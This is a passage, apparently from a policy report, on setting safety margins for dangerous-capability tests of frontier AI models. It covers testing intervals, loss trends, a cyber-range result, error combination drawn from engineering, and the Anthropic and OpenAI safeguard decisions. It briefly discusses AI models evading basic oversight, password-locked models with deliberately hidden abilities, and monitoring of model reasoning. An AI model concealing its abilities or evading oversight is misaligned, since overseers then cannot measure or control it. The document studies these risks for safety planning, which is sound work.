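A footnote in Anthropic's 2026 policy provides two usable values for *g*. In its example, training computation triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate, two such years of progress fit into one, and effective compute grows 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic offers these numbers as an illustration, not a measurement. The table applies them to a sixfold margin and to the model that scored 39 on the example test.

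| Growth in a year | Interval | Growth between tests | Room left in a sixfold margin | Successor's score at the next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3 months | 1.7-fold | 3.5 | 45 |
| 9-fold | 6 months | 3-fold | 2 | 51 |
| 81-fold | 3 months | 3-fold | 2 | 51 |
| 81-fold | 6 months | 9-fold | None | 62 |

If a developer has a sixfold margin and reserves a factor of two for other errors, a factor of three is left for growth between tests. The developer can then wait six months between tests if growth is ninefold a year, but only three months if it is 81-fold a year. If a risk report contains information that is seven months old, growth over that time would be 3.6-fold at the slower rate and 13-fold at the faster one.

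The faster rate matters because a doubling of the rate of progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. An interval that was safe under normal progress would therefore become too long at about the time the company most needed a current assessment.

Measured growth rates have already changed by this much. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about an update to METR's figures, notes that METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. With models from 2024 and 2025, the estimated doubling time fell to about three and a half months, or about tenfold growth a year. Over six months, time horizons would grow 1.8-fold at the first rate and 3.2-fold at the second. A developer that had set a twofold margin in time horizon based on the first estimate would have had to test about twice as often to stay within it.

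Industry-wide trends can also hide a change at one company. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) argues that OpenAI's rate of progress on this index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Growth in the industry's leading score sped up only once, because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI and then overtaking it. If Anthropic had set its testing interval from the industry trend in late 2025, it would have missed the doubling of its own rate.

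Rates also differ between fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress since reasoning models appeared on three of four measures. On the fourth, based on the machine learning benchmark WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. A developer should therefore use its own models to estimate *g* separately for each dangerous capability, and plan on the fastest plausible rate, not the average.

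### Why a fall in loss is not a measure of capability

If a developer sets the interval between tests in effective compute, the tests come closer together when progress speeds up. A developer that tests at every fourfold increase would test about every seven and a half months if effective compute grew ninefold a year, and more often than every four months if it grew 81-fold. But the developer has to be able to measure effective compute. In its 2023 framework, Anthropic suggested tracking capabilities as they scale, for example through *cross-entropy loss* on a test set.

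Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token in the text, the tester takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

*Pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity, is a model's loss after its main training but before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

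In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and proposed that developers use the measure as a basis for shared safety standards (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). All the models were tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

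According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Six months at the new rate lowers loss by 0.078, almost as much as the difference between those two models. At the earlier average rate, the same reduction would have taken about three and a half years.

Tests don't necessarily need to be seven times as frequent now, mainly because pretraining loss leaves out improvements made to a model after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about equal pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,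 released almost three years later, though the models improved greatly. The slow rate before 2026 therefore understates how fast capability was growing, which makes the acceleration look larger than it was.

Broader measures do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesised in December 2026 that differences in how well models use additional output tokens could explain why loss departs from its earlier trend while two capability indices do not.

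The size of the break is uncertain too. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer produces fewer, longer tokens, each is harder to predict, so loss per token can rise even when the model predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the result.

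Another objection accepts the figures but doubts that the new rate will last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the steep fall reflects catching up and may soon slow down. This is plausible, and it would make 0.156 a poor forecast for 2027. But if two years of research can reach a model within a few months, a testing interval based on average growth will be too long whenever that happens.

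Loss can still help decide when to test, because a developer can measure it before spending months on reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan is more doubtful about using loss to limit development. As Lorica notes in describing Anthropic's reply, developers barred from lowering their loss could put more effort into reinforcement learning instead. They would have less reason to avoid a loss trigger that only required another test.

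Loss cannot be the only trigger for retesting, though. Measured by loss, effective compute would have grown very little from GPT-4o to o3, so only the calendar interval would have prompted a retest, not a rule to retest at every fourfold increase. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much capability growth such a rule would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose about 52% as fast as the leading open models' scores, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

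If the index rises evenly with the logarithm of effective compute, and the leading models improve ninefold a year, they could improve by a factor of 9^(0.52/2), or about 1.8, in six months without any change in loss. That is more than the factor of 1.5 that Anthropic's original design had to spare. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, whose developers may do far more reinforcement learning. A developer should therefore retest after a set fall in loss, a set time or a large round of reinforcement learning, whichever comes first.

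### A jump from no successes to no failures

All these calculations assume that test scores rise gradually. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports a result that did not fit that assumption. Zero Energy is a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, that AISI built. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each did so in every run they completed.

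The network was a serious test. AISI's earlier ranges each contained a weakness that the designers had planted for models to find, but this one had no planted route. It also followed many standard recommendations for defence, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details of the runs:

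| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result doesn't describe what the public can do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards is the right choice for measuring capability. The lack of a security team and the setup error weaken any claim about real companies. But if all three models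 had the same advantages, those advantages don't explain why one always failed and the others always succeeded.

The contrast is also unlikely to be due to chance. With 95% confidence, 11 successes in 11 runs put GPT-6 Astra's true success rate above 76%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and if it had 12, its true rate is below 22% at the same confidence level. Even the gap between those limits is 2.4 in log-odds, three times the width of a margin from 40% to 60%.

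The underlying skill may still have improved smoothly. Suppose an attack needs 20 steps in a row. A model that succeeds at each step 85% of the time will complete the attack in about 4% of its attempts, while one that succeeds 99% of the time will complete it in about 82%. A tester who records only whether the whole attack worked will see little progress for a long time and then a sudden jump. Counting the steps a model completes gives earlier warning.

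No action threshold on Zero Energy's success rate would have helped a developer. Whether the threshold was 10%, 40% or 70%, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it and the next model tested would have been far above it. The warning has to come from easier tests, spaced closely enough in difficulty that a model can't go from failing one to mastering the next within a single testing interval. AISI's published sequence of tests had a wide gap in difficulty. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's small, weakly defended network in April, and by mid-November OpenAI's models had beaten AISI's hardest one.

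Developers must also plan for the time it takes to build tests that fill such gaps. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and its chief executive said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. In five months, models improve by a factor of 2.5 at ninefold annual growth and by a factor of 6.2 at 81-fold annual growth. At the faster rate, a developer that began building its next test only when a model passed the last one could use up a sixfold margin before the new test was ready.

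## Combining the allowances into one margin

A developer needs one margin between the action threshold and the capability of concern, but it has estimated several errors separately. The methods for estimating three of them are in "Estimating how far a test falls short of what the model can do", "Allowing for improvements made after the assessment" and "Setting the interval between tests". The upper confidence bound from "Choosing the test, the unit and the allowance for chance error" already covers chance error, so the developer leaves chance error out when adding up the allowances.

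### Expected shifts and the uncertainty around them

Suppose a developer's past tests underestimated its models' real ability by a factor of two in effective compute on average, and rarely by more than a factor of three. The factor of two is the *expected shift*, an error the developer should expect to recur. The remaining factor of 1.5 (3/2) is the *uncertainty* around that shift.

The margin includes expected shifts in full. If a test usually underestimates ability and a model usually improves after release, both effects put real ability above the score, so neither offsets the other. Adding uncertainties in full would overstate their combined size when the errors are independent, because the errors are unlikely all to take their worst values at once. The variances of independent errors add up, so the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties (the *root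 sum of squares*). For example, two independent uncertainties of 3 and 4 points combine to √(9 + 16) = 5 points, not 7.

If *s* stands for each expected shift and *d* for the uncertainty around it, all at the same confidence level, then

margin = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …) + √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + …)

Effective compute grows by multiplication, so the formula applies to logarithms, and adding logarithms means multiplying factors. With *S* for each expected factor and *F* for each uncertainty factor,

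*M* = *S*₁ × *S*₂ × … × exp(√((ln *F*₁)² + (ln *F*₂)² + …))

Engineers and toxicologists have used versions of this calculation for decades, with better data than AI developers have.

### Guard bands in measurement

Laboratories often have to decide from an imperfect measurement whether something meets a legal limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, reproduces the international guide to such decisions, JCGM 106. The guide separates the limit on the true value, *T*, from the highest reading that the laboratory will accept, *A*. The gap between them is a *guard band*:

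*w* = *T* − *A* = *rU*, where *U* = 2*u*

Here *u* is the standard uncertainty of the measurement and *r* is usually 1. One of the guide's examples is a limit of 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per litre of waste water. If the standard uncertainty were 1 nanogram, the laboratory would accept readings up to 8. With normally distributed errors, an accepted sample would have at most a 2.3% chance of being over the limit. Without a guard band, a sample that read right at the limit would be accepted with up to a 50% chance of being over it.

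A guard band can also sit on the other side of the limit. In another of the guide's examples, police enforce a limit of 100 km/h with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they issue tickets only at about 107 km/h or above. The choice of side depends on which mistake is worse, and a developer testing for dangerous capabilities is in the laboratory's position.

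A guard band works only if the property is a single quantity with essentially one true value and the laboratory has already corrected every significant systematic error it knows of. It therefore covers only the uncertainty part of a safety margin. In one of the guide's examples, a laboratory testing for a banned steroid checks for systematic errors by adding a known amount of the steroid to ten clean samples and measuring them. An AI tester can't prepare a model with a known amount of dangerous ability. Password-locked models come closest, but researchers hid those abilities on purpose.

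OIML also points out that a factory whose products are rarely near the limit has fewer chances to make wrong decisions. AI developers can't count on this, because they try to make each model more capable than the last.

### Trip setpoints in nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor shuts down automatically, or *trips*, when an instrument reading reaches a *setpoint*. Engineers start from the *analytical limit*, the value by which protection must begin if the plant is to stay safe, and place the setpoint short of it. The reactor company Babcock & Wilcox set out its formulas in a submission to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2012). For a quantity such as pressure, which rises towards its limit,

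setpoint = analytical limit − (channel uncertainty + discretionary margin)

channel uncertainty = √(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + …) + *B*

The *e* terms are random, independent errors, and *B* is *bias*, an error that always has the same sign. If engineers know the size and direction of a bias, they can calibrate it out. Otherwise they add it in full, in the worse direction, as they do with errors that don't follow a normal distribution. When two errors share a cause, engineers add them together first and put the total under the square root as a single term.

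In the company's example of a pressure instrument, three of the errors are 2.5%, 0.5% and 0.25% of the instrument's range. Combining them by root sum of squares gives 2.56%, while simple addition gives 3.25%, so under the first method the two smaller errors add little to the total. Those three errors alone would put the setpoint at about 1,019 pounds per square inch, 28 below the analytical limit of 1,047. The plant's normal pressure goes no higher than 892, far enough below the setpoint to avoid unnecessary trips. An AI developer has no such normal range, because capability keeps rising and will eventually cross any fixed line.

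Nuclear engineers also have to show where their numbers came from. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (Regulatory Guide 1.105, 2021) endorses an industry standard, ISA 67.04.01, under which each random error term must cover 95% of cases with 95% confidence. If an engineer used the largest of *n* past errors as the bound, the chance that it covered less than 95% of cases would be 0.95^*n*, so the engineer would need about 60 comparable cases to bring that chance below 5%. AI developers have results from only a handful of elicitation experiments, mostly on different models and tests.

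When data are scarce, the standard also allows the engineer to use a bounding estimate, a value that the error should not exceed. The engineer must document the reasons for it. This is the more realistic option for AI, although the margin then depends on how sound those reasons are.

Nuclear specialists have disagreed about how to combine errors that build up over time. If an instrument can drift by 1% in six months, NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), a draft that differs from the guide the agency later adopted, would have required an allowance of 2% for a year. Babcock & Wilcox treated drift as random and used root sum of squares, which would give 1.4%. The case for full addition is stronger for AI, because developers are deliberately increasing capability. If capability doubles in each of two periods, it grows fourfold, but combining the doublings by root sum of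 squares would allow for only about 2.7-fold growth.

### Tenfold factors in toxicology

To estimate a safe dose for people, toxicologists often take a dose from an animal study and divide it by *uncertainty factors*:

safe dose = dose from the animal study / (*F*₁ × *F*₂ × …)

The US Environmental Protection Agency typically uses a factor of 10 to extrapolate from animals to humans. Multiplying by another 10 for differences between people gives a combined factor of 100. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* recommends that an international group of experts evaluate the scientific basis for the factor of 100.

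Multiplying the factors assumes the worst about every step at once. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* discusses the criticism that this makes the result too cautious. If the two factors of 10 were independent and reflected only uncertainty, combining them by root sum of squares on a log scale would reduce the total from 100 to 10^√2, or about 26. But the default factor for animal studies assumes that humans are more sensitive than the animals, so part of it is an expected shift and should be multiplied in full. Replacing the defaults with probabilities also requires knowing each factor's distribution and the correlations between factors. In one set of hypothetical cases, the choice of distribution alone changed the conclusions.

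Better data can replace part of a default factor. When the EPA can calculate how much of an inhaled chemical reaches the affected tissue, it reduces the animal-to-human factor from 10 to √10, which it rounds to 3. For a gas that damages a rat's nasal passages, the equivalent human concentration is about a fifth of the rat's under the standard calculation. The total factor is then 5 × 3 = 15, more cautious than the default of 10. The EPA sees signs that better data would bring the two concentrations much closer, which would cut the total to about 3.

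Toxicologists can also check their defaults against data on many chemicals, and EFSA cites such comparisons going back to 1983. AI developers have no comparable record of how far past assessments fell short. A new scaffold can also make a model more capable after it has been assessed, whereas a chemical's toxicity doesn't change in this way. However, developers don't need much data to start with a default factor. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) describes factors of 10 or 3 as common defaults for chemicals without data of their own. AI developers could adopt similar defaults, as long as they replaced them when evidence arrived.

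### A worked example

This example uses invented inputs. The uncertainty factors are one-sided 95% bounds, so, for instance, growth before the next test has a 5% chance of exceeding 4 × 1.5 = 6.

| Source of error | Expected shift | Uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the next test | 4 | 1.5 |
| Weak elicitation | 2 | 1.5 |
| Later enhancements | 3 | 2 |

The expected shifts multiply to 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. If the errors are independent and roughly normal in logarithms, the uncertainties combine to

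exp(√(0.405² + 0.405² + 0.693²)) ≈ 2.5

so the margin is about 59-fold. Stacking the worst cases, as toxicologists do, gives 6 × 3 × 6 = 108. The 95% level is a choice too. At 99%, the combined uncertainty rises to about 3.6 and the margin to 86.

On the test from earlier sections, each doubling of effective compute adds 0.3 to the log-odds, and the capability of concern corresponds to a score of 60. A 59-fold margin in effective compute puts the action threshold at a score of about 20, and the 108-fold margin puts it at about 17. The original threshold of 40, which was 20 points below the capability of concern, allowed for only a 6.5-fold increase in effective compute.

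Assuming effective compute grows ninefold a year, the 59-fold margin equals about 22 months of growth. Growth before the next test accounts for 7.6 of those months, weak elicitation for 3.8, later enhancements for 6 and the combined uncertainty for 4.9. If effective compute grew 81-fold a year, the same margin would equal only 11 months of growth.

A model that scores just under 20 shows why the threshold is so far below the capability of concern. If all three expected shifts occur, the model's untested successor will be as capable as a model that scores about 50 on a perfect test, and only the allowance for uncertainty will separate it from that capability.

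### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Margin | Years at ninefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 1.9 |
| Retest at every doubling instead of every fourfold rise | 30 | 1.5 |
| Later enhancements worth 10, not 3 | 197 | 2.4 |
| Uncertainty about later enhancements of 4, not 2 | 108 | 2.1 |
| No uncertainty about later enhancements | 43 | 1.7 |
| No uncertainty about growth before the next test | 54 | 1.8 |

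Doubling any expected shift doubles the margin, so the most important input is the one that could be furthest wrong, which here is the shift from later enhancements. That shift could plausibly be tenfold, since Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning training alone was about 10. Knowing exactly how much growth will occur before the next test would narrow the margin by only 9%, for the same reason that the small errors hardly mattered in the pressure instrument.

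The developer controls the retest interval more directly than any other input, and shortening it from a fourfold rise to a doubling halves the margin. If testers eliminate the expected twofold shortfall through better elicitation, the margin also halves, from 59 to 30, but the model's measured ability doubles, so on average the model is no further from the action threshold than before. Better elicitation helps by reducing the uncertainty and by catching models whose hidden ability is larger than expected.

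### Double counting, omissions and shared causes

The inputs can overlap. Effective compute includes better algorithms, and some of those may be the same fine-tuning methods that the developer has already counted as later enhancements. If a factor of 1.5 appears in both places, counting it only once reduces the margin from 59 to 39. The NRC's 2014 draft prohibits a similar mistake. One of its tolerances may include either a certain allowance or the uncertainties that make it up, but not both.

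Multiplying 4 by 3 also assumes that a single model goes through both changes. This could happen if someone stole the untested successor and then improved it. A developer that could rule out theft, and any use of the successor with newly improved tools, could calculate a separate, smaller margin for each model. The released model would need a margin for weak elicitation and later enhancements of 2 × 3 × 2.2, or about 13. Its successor would need a margin for growth and weak elicitation of 4 × 2 × 1.8, or about 14. A margin of about 14 would cover both. A developer should therefore write down what could happen to each model before multiplying the allowances.

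Leaving an error out is more dangerous than counting one twice. The NRC reports that inadequate allowances for drift and changing conditions led to operational problems at nuclear plants, and that some plants may have operated outside their permitted values. The worked example also omits the time needed to build safeguards. If that takes six months, ninefold annual growth adds another factor of 3, for a margin of 177. The example also assumes that the capability of concern begins at 60. If danger begins at 45, the developer needs another factor of 4. The EU's Code of Practice, covered in "Checking and revising a margin", adds an allowance for safeguards that fail.

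The hardest assumption to defend is that the three errors are independent. Reasoning training pushed all three in the same direction. It weakened existing tests, because they had not allowed models enough tokens to think. It also provided a way to improve existing models and made the next generation stronger.

| Relation between the uncertainties | Combined uncertainty | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.5 | 59 |
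| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 3.5 | 83 |
| Independent, but with the one for later enhancements added in full | 3.5 | 85 |
| All at their worst together | 4.5 | 108 |

The third row follows Babcock & Wilcox's rule for errors that are not normally distributed. The rule seems appropriate for later enhancements because most new methods help a little, but occasionally one helps enormously.

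The choice of method makes a fairly small difference. Stacking the uncertainties raises the margin from 59 to 108, which is equivalent to a little over three months of progress at ninefold annual growth and lowers the action threshold on the example test by about four points. A developer that can't show its errors are independent should stack them. It should put more effort into estimating the expected shifts, because a margin that allows for a threefold improvement will be too small if the next one is tenfold, however the uncertainties are combined.

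### From effective compute to a particular skill

To set an action threshold, the developer has to convert the margin from effective compute into a score, and the result depends on the skill because different skills improve at different rates. The table shows this conversion for a 59-fold margin at three rates of improvement, with the capability of concern at a score of 60 in each case.

| Log-odds added by each doubling | Action threshold |
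|---|---|
| 0.15 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 4 |

If the developer assumes the slowest rate but the skill improves at the fastest, the developer will act at 38 when it should have acted at 4. No model has yet reached 60, so the developer can't measure the rate over the whole range and has to extrapolate from weaker models across almost six doublings. AISI's Zero Energy network, where one model never succeeded and its successors always did, shows how wrong such an extrapolation can be.

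Enhancements improve some skills more than others, as OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss showed in biology and hacking. Each capability of concern therefore needs its own margin calculation, even if the developer uses the same retest interval for all of them.

A 40-task test cannot show that a model is below a threshold of 4%, because even a model that fails every task has an upper bound of 7% on its success rate. For a threshold that low, the developer would need many more tasks or an easier test that weaker models can partly solve.

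### If nearly every model crosses the line

A margin that represents 1.9 years of progress will catch nearly every leading model released in the two years before the dangerous one. If the capability of concern is already that close, each new model will set off the alarm, and staff may stop taking it seriously. The NRC draft likewise warns that a high rate of false detections could undermine a check's credibility, and that unnecessary activations of safety systems could make a nuclear plant less safe.

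The objection is strong if the only possible response to an alarm is to pause development or impose every safeguard at once, but it doesn't show that the margin is wrong. If the inputs are accurate, a developer that narrows the margin to avoid alarms is choosing to miss some dangerous models.

Better measurement can help, but even eliminating all the uncertainty in the example would leave a margin of 24. Changing what can happen between tests would reduce the margin more. If the developer retested at every doubling, kept the weights secure and could block each new enhancement as soon as it appeared, it would need a margin of only 2 × 2 × 1.8, or about 7. That requires excellent security and monitoring, so some safeguards would have to be in place before the developer could adopt the narrower margin.

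A wide margin is more practical if the developer responds in stages. In the example, a score of 20 could trigger inexpensive measures, such as deeper elicitation, retests at every doubling and starting work on stronger safeguards. Because the more frequent tests halve the margin, the full safeguards could wait until a score of about 26. The two scores are close, but the developer would already have begun preparing the safeguards by the time they were needed.

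Google DeepMind builds some of this flexibility into its alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level, then draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on stronger safeguards. But if the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the company may adjust the alert threshold instead. The framework describes alert thresholds as "marginally" earlier than critical levels, so the company probably doesn't intend anything like a 59-fold margin.

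In April 2026 the company added a lower tier, *Tracked Capability Levels*. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post that the company updated for the occasion, present them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. A critical level marks a heightened risk of severe harm, while a tracked level marks a heightened risk of "significant but not severe" harm. Google DeepMind has defined two:

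| Tracked level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant harm |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out its significantly undermining human control |

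Hacking and manipulation have no tracked level. If a model reaches the weapons level, the company develops safeguards, tests them and assesses the remaining risk before an external release. At a critical level, the company must also produce a *safety case*, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. For stealth, it assesses the risk periodically, including the risk from high-risk uses inside the company. If that risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

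This is a graded response because some measures begin before a model can contribute to severe harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's team, supports the change for that reason. The post also criticizes the framework for not explaining where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, and for defining the stealth level vaguely.

A tracked level can't serve as a safety margin, because Google DeepMind defines it by a smaller harm, not by how far a test could be wrong or how much a model could improve before the next test. Suppose a tracked level corresponds to a true score of 40 and the critical level to 60. A model with a true score of 60 that scores 35 because of weak elicitation will appear to be below both levels. The tracked level therefore needs its own action threshold and margin.

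## What to do when no margin can be shown

The 59-fold margin came from invented inputs. A real developer may be unable to defend a figure for some of them, as Anthropic found when it dropped its sixfold margin. The developer still has to decide whether to strengthen a model's safeguards, so it needs a rule that doesn't depend on a numerical margin.

### Acting as though the model has crossed

Under Anthropic's 2024–25 framework, if staff could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a capability threshold, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. The company would move the model from ASL-2, the second of its AI safety levels, to the stronger safeguards of ASL-3. It would also test the model again to confirm that it didn't need ASL-4.

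To avoid the upgrade, staff had to make a case in four parts. First, they had to map the most likely ways of causing harm with the model and argue that they had omitted no route with substantial risk. Second, their tests had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and they had to check that its failures weren't caused by a faulty test. Third, they had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from a version of the model without refusals. Fourth, they had to forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next round. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decided whether the case was good enough.

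A fixed action threshold puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is dangerous. On the example test, a model that scores 35 is below the threshold of 40, so the developer does nothing unless somebody produces a higher score. Under Anthropic's rule, the developer would have to act on the same score if the testers couldn't show that the model is below 60, for example because they used a small token budget and didn't know how much a larger one would add.

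The rule therefore serves as a margin, because the less staff know about their errors, the further below the capability of concern the developer has to act. Anthropic anticipated this, writing that there might be a substantial period when staff could not rule out the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

Like the confidence-bound rule, this gives a developer a reason to improve its tests. But "sufficiently far" has no numerical definition, and the company that makes the case also judges it. Under commercial pressure, the company could accept a weaker case without changing its written policy.

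The rule also depends on the developer having a fallback when the case fails. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic planned to use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network. If those were inadequate too, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would not train an equally capable model until its security met the standard. For a model just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold rise in effective compute, so that the unknown margin would have less growth to cover.

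### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model that Anthropic released with ASL-3 safeguards. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives results for both Opus 4 and a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, which stayed at ASL-2.

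| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in people's plans for acquiring a biological weapon | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task | Rules the capability out below 50% and in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 64% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
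| Designing DNA that evades screening | A complete design for at least one pathogen | None | None |

The first row comes from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. Plans written with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average (±13 points), against 63% (±13) with Opus 4 and 42% (±11) with Sonnet 4. Opus 4's uplift was below the 2.8 line, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

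The size of the trial supports that decision. If *m* is a group's average score and *e* its standard error, an approximate one-sided 95% upper bound on the ratio of two averages is

ratio × exp(1.645 × √((*e*₁/*m*₁)² + (*e*₂/*m*₂)²))

If the ± figures are 95% intervals, the bound is about 4.0 for Opus 4 and just under 2.8 for Sonnet 4. The confidence-bound rule would then have led to the same two decisions Anthropic made. If the figures are standard errors, Sonnet 4's bound is also well above 2.8.

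The virology tasks had two lines, and a score between them was inconclusive, so the developer had to gather more evidence. Opus 4 scored above the upper line on one task and between the lines on the other. Sonnet 4 scored between the lines on both, yet Anthropic commented that it remained below the line that would rule the capability in. That reasoning treats the model as safe unless it is shown to be dangerous, whereas the default rule required other evidence that Sonnet 4 was safe at ASL-2. Anthropic had some such evidence. Outside experts found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4, and the trial showed less improvement, though it had used an earlier version of the model.

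Some of the evidence was in Opus 4's favor. It scored far below the cutoff on the weapons questions, every participant in the trial made critical errors, and experts who probed the model thought its mistakes would have stopped many attackers. But those experts also noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process. Anthropic could not turn this conflicting evidence into a distance from the threshold.

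According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that its next most advanced model would get stronger safeguards even if staff had not yet established that it needed them. Anthropic wanted the safeguards ready before they were necessary and wanted to start improving them in use. It also said that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Because the company decided early, staff did not have to finish that work under the pressure of a launch date.

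The safeguards included classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers in real time and block those involving a narrow range of dangerous biology. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around them. It protected the weights with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed Opus 4 was below the threshold.

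### ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classed as High for biological risk. A model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that this model could do this.

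The test results showed only a small advance. The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, though even GPT-4o had beaten the average human score of 40%. It was better than any earlier model at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but still scored below the median expert's 42%. On questions about practical know-how, it beat the 80th-percentile score for experts with doctorates (63%), but not the experts' consensus score (80%).

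The clearest improvement was in work that combines many sources. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard questions that require searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. If the questions were equally hard, a model no better than o3 would get four or more right about one time in 20, so this result is suggestive but not strong evidence.

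Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They thought it had substantial potential to help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that some of the agent's errors could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The people it helped most were therefore not the novices in OpenAI's definition.

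OpenAI acted because of the trend in its models. Earlier ones were already "on the cusp" of High, and it reasoned that several improvements that each looked minor could together take a model across the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn that the same thing can happen when each new open model is compared only with the best one already available.

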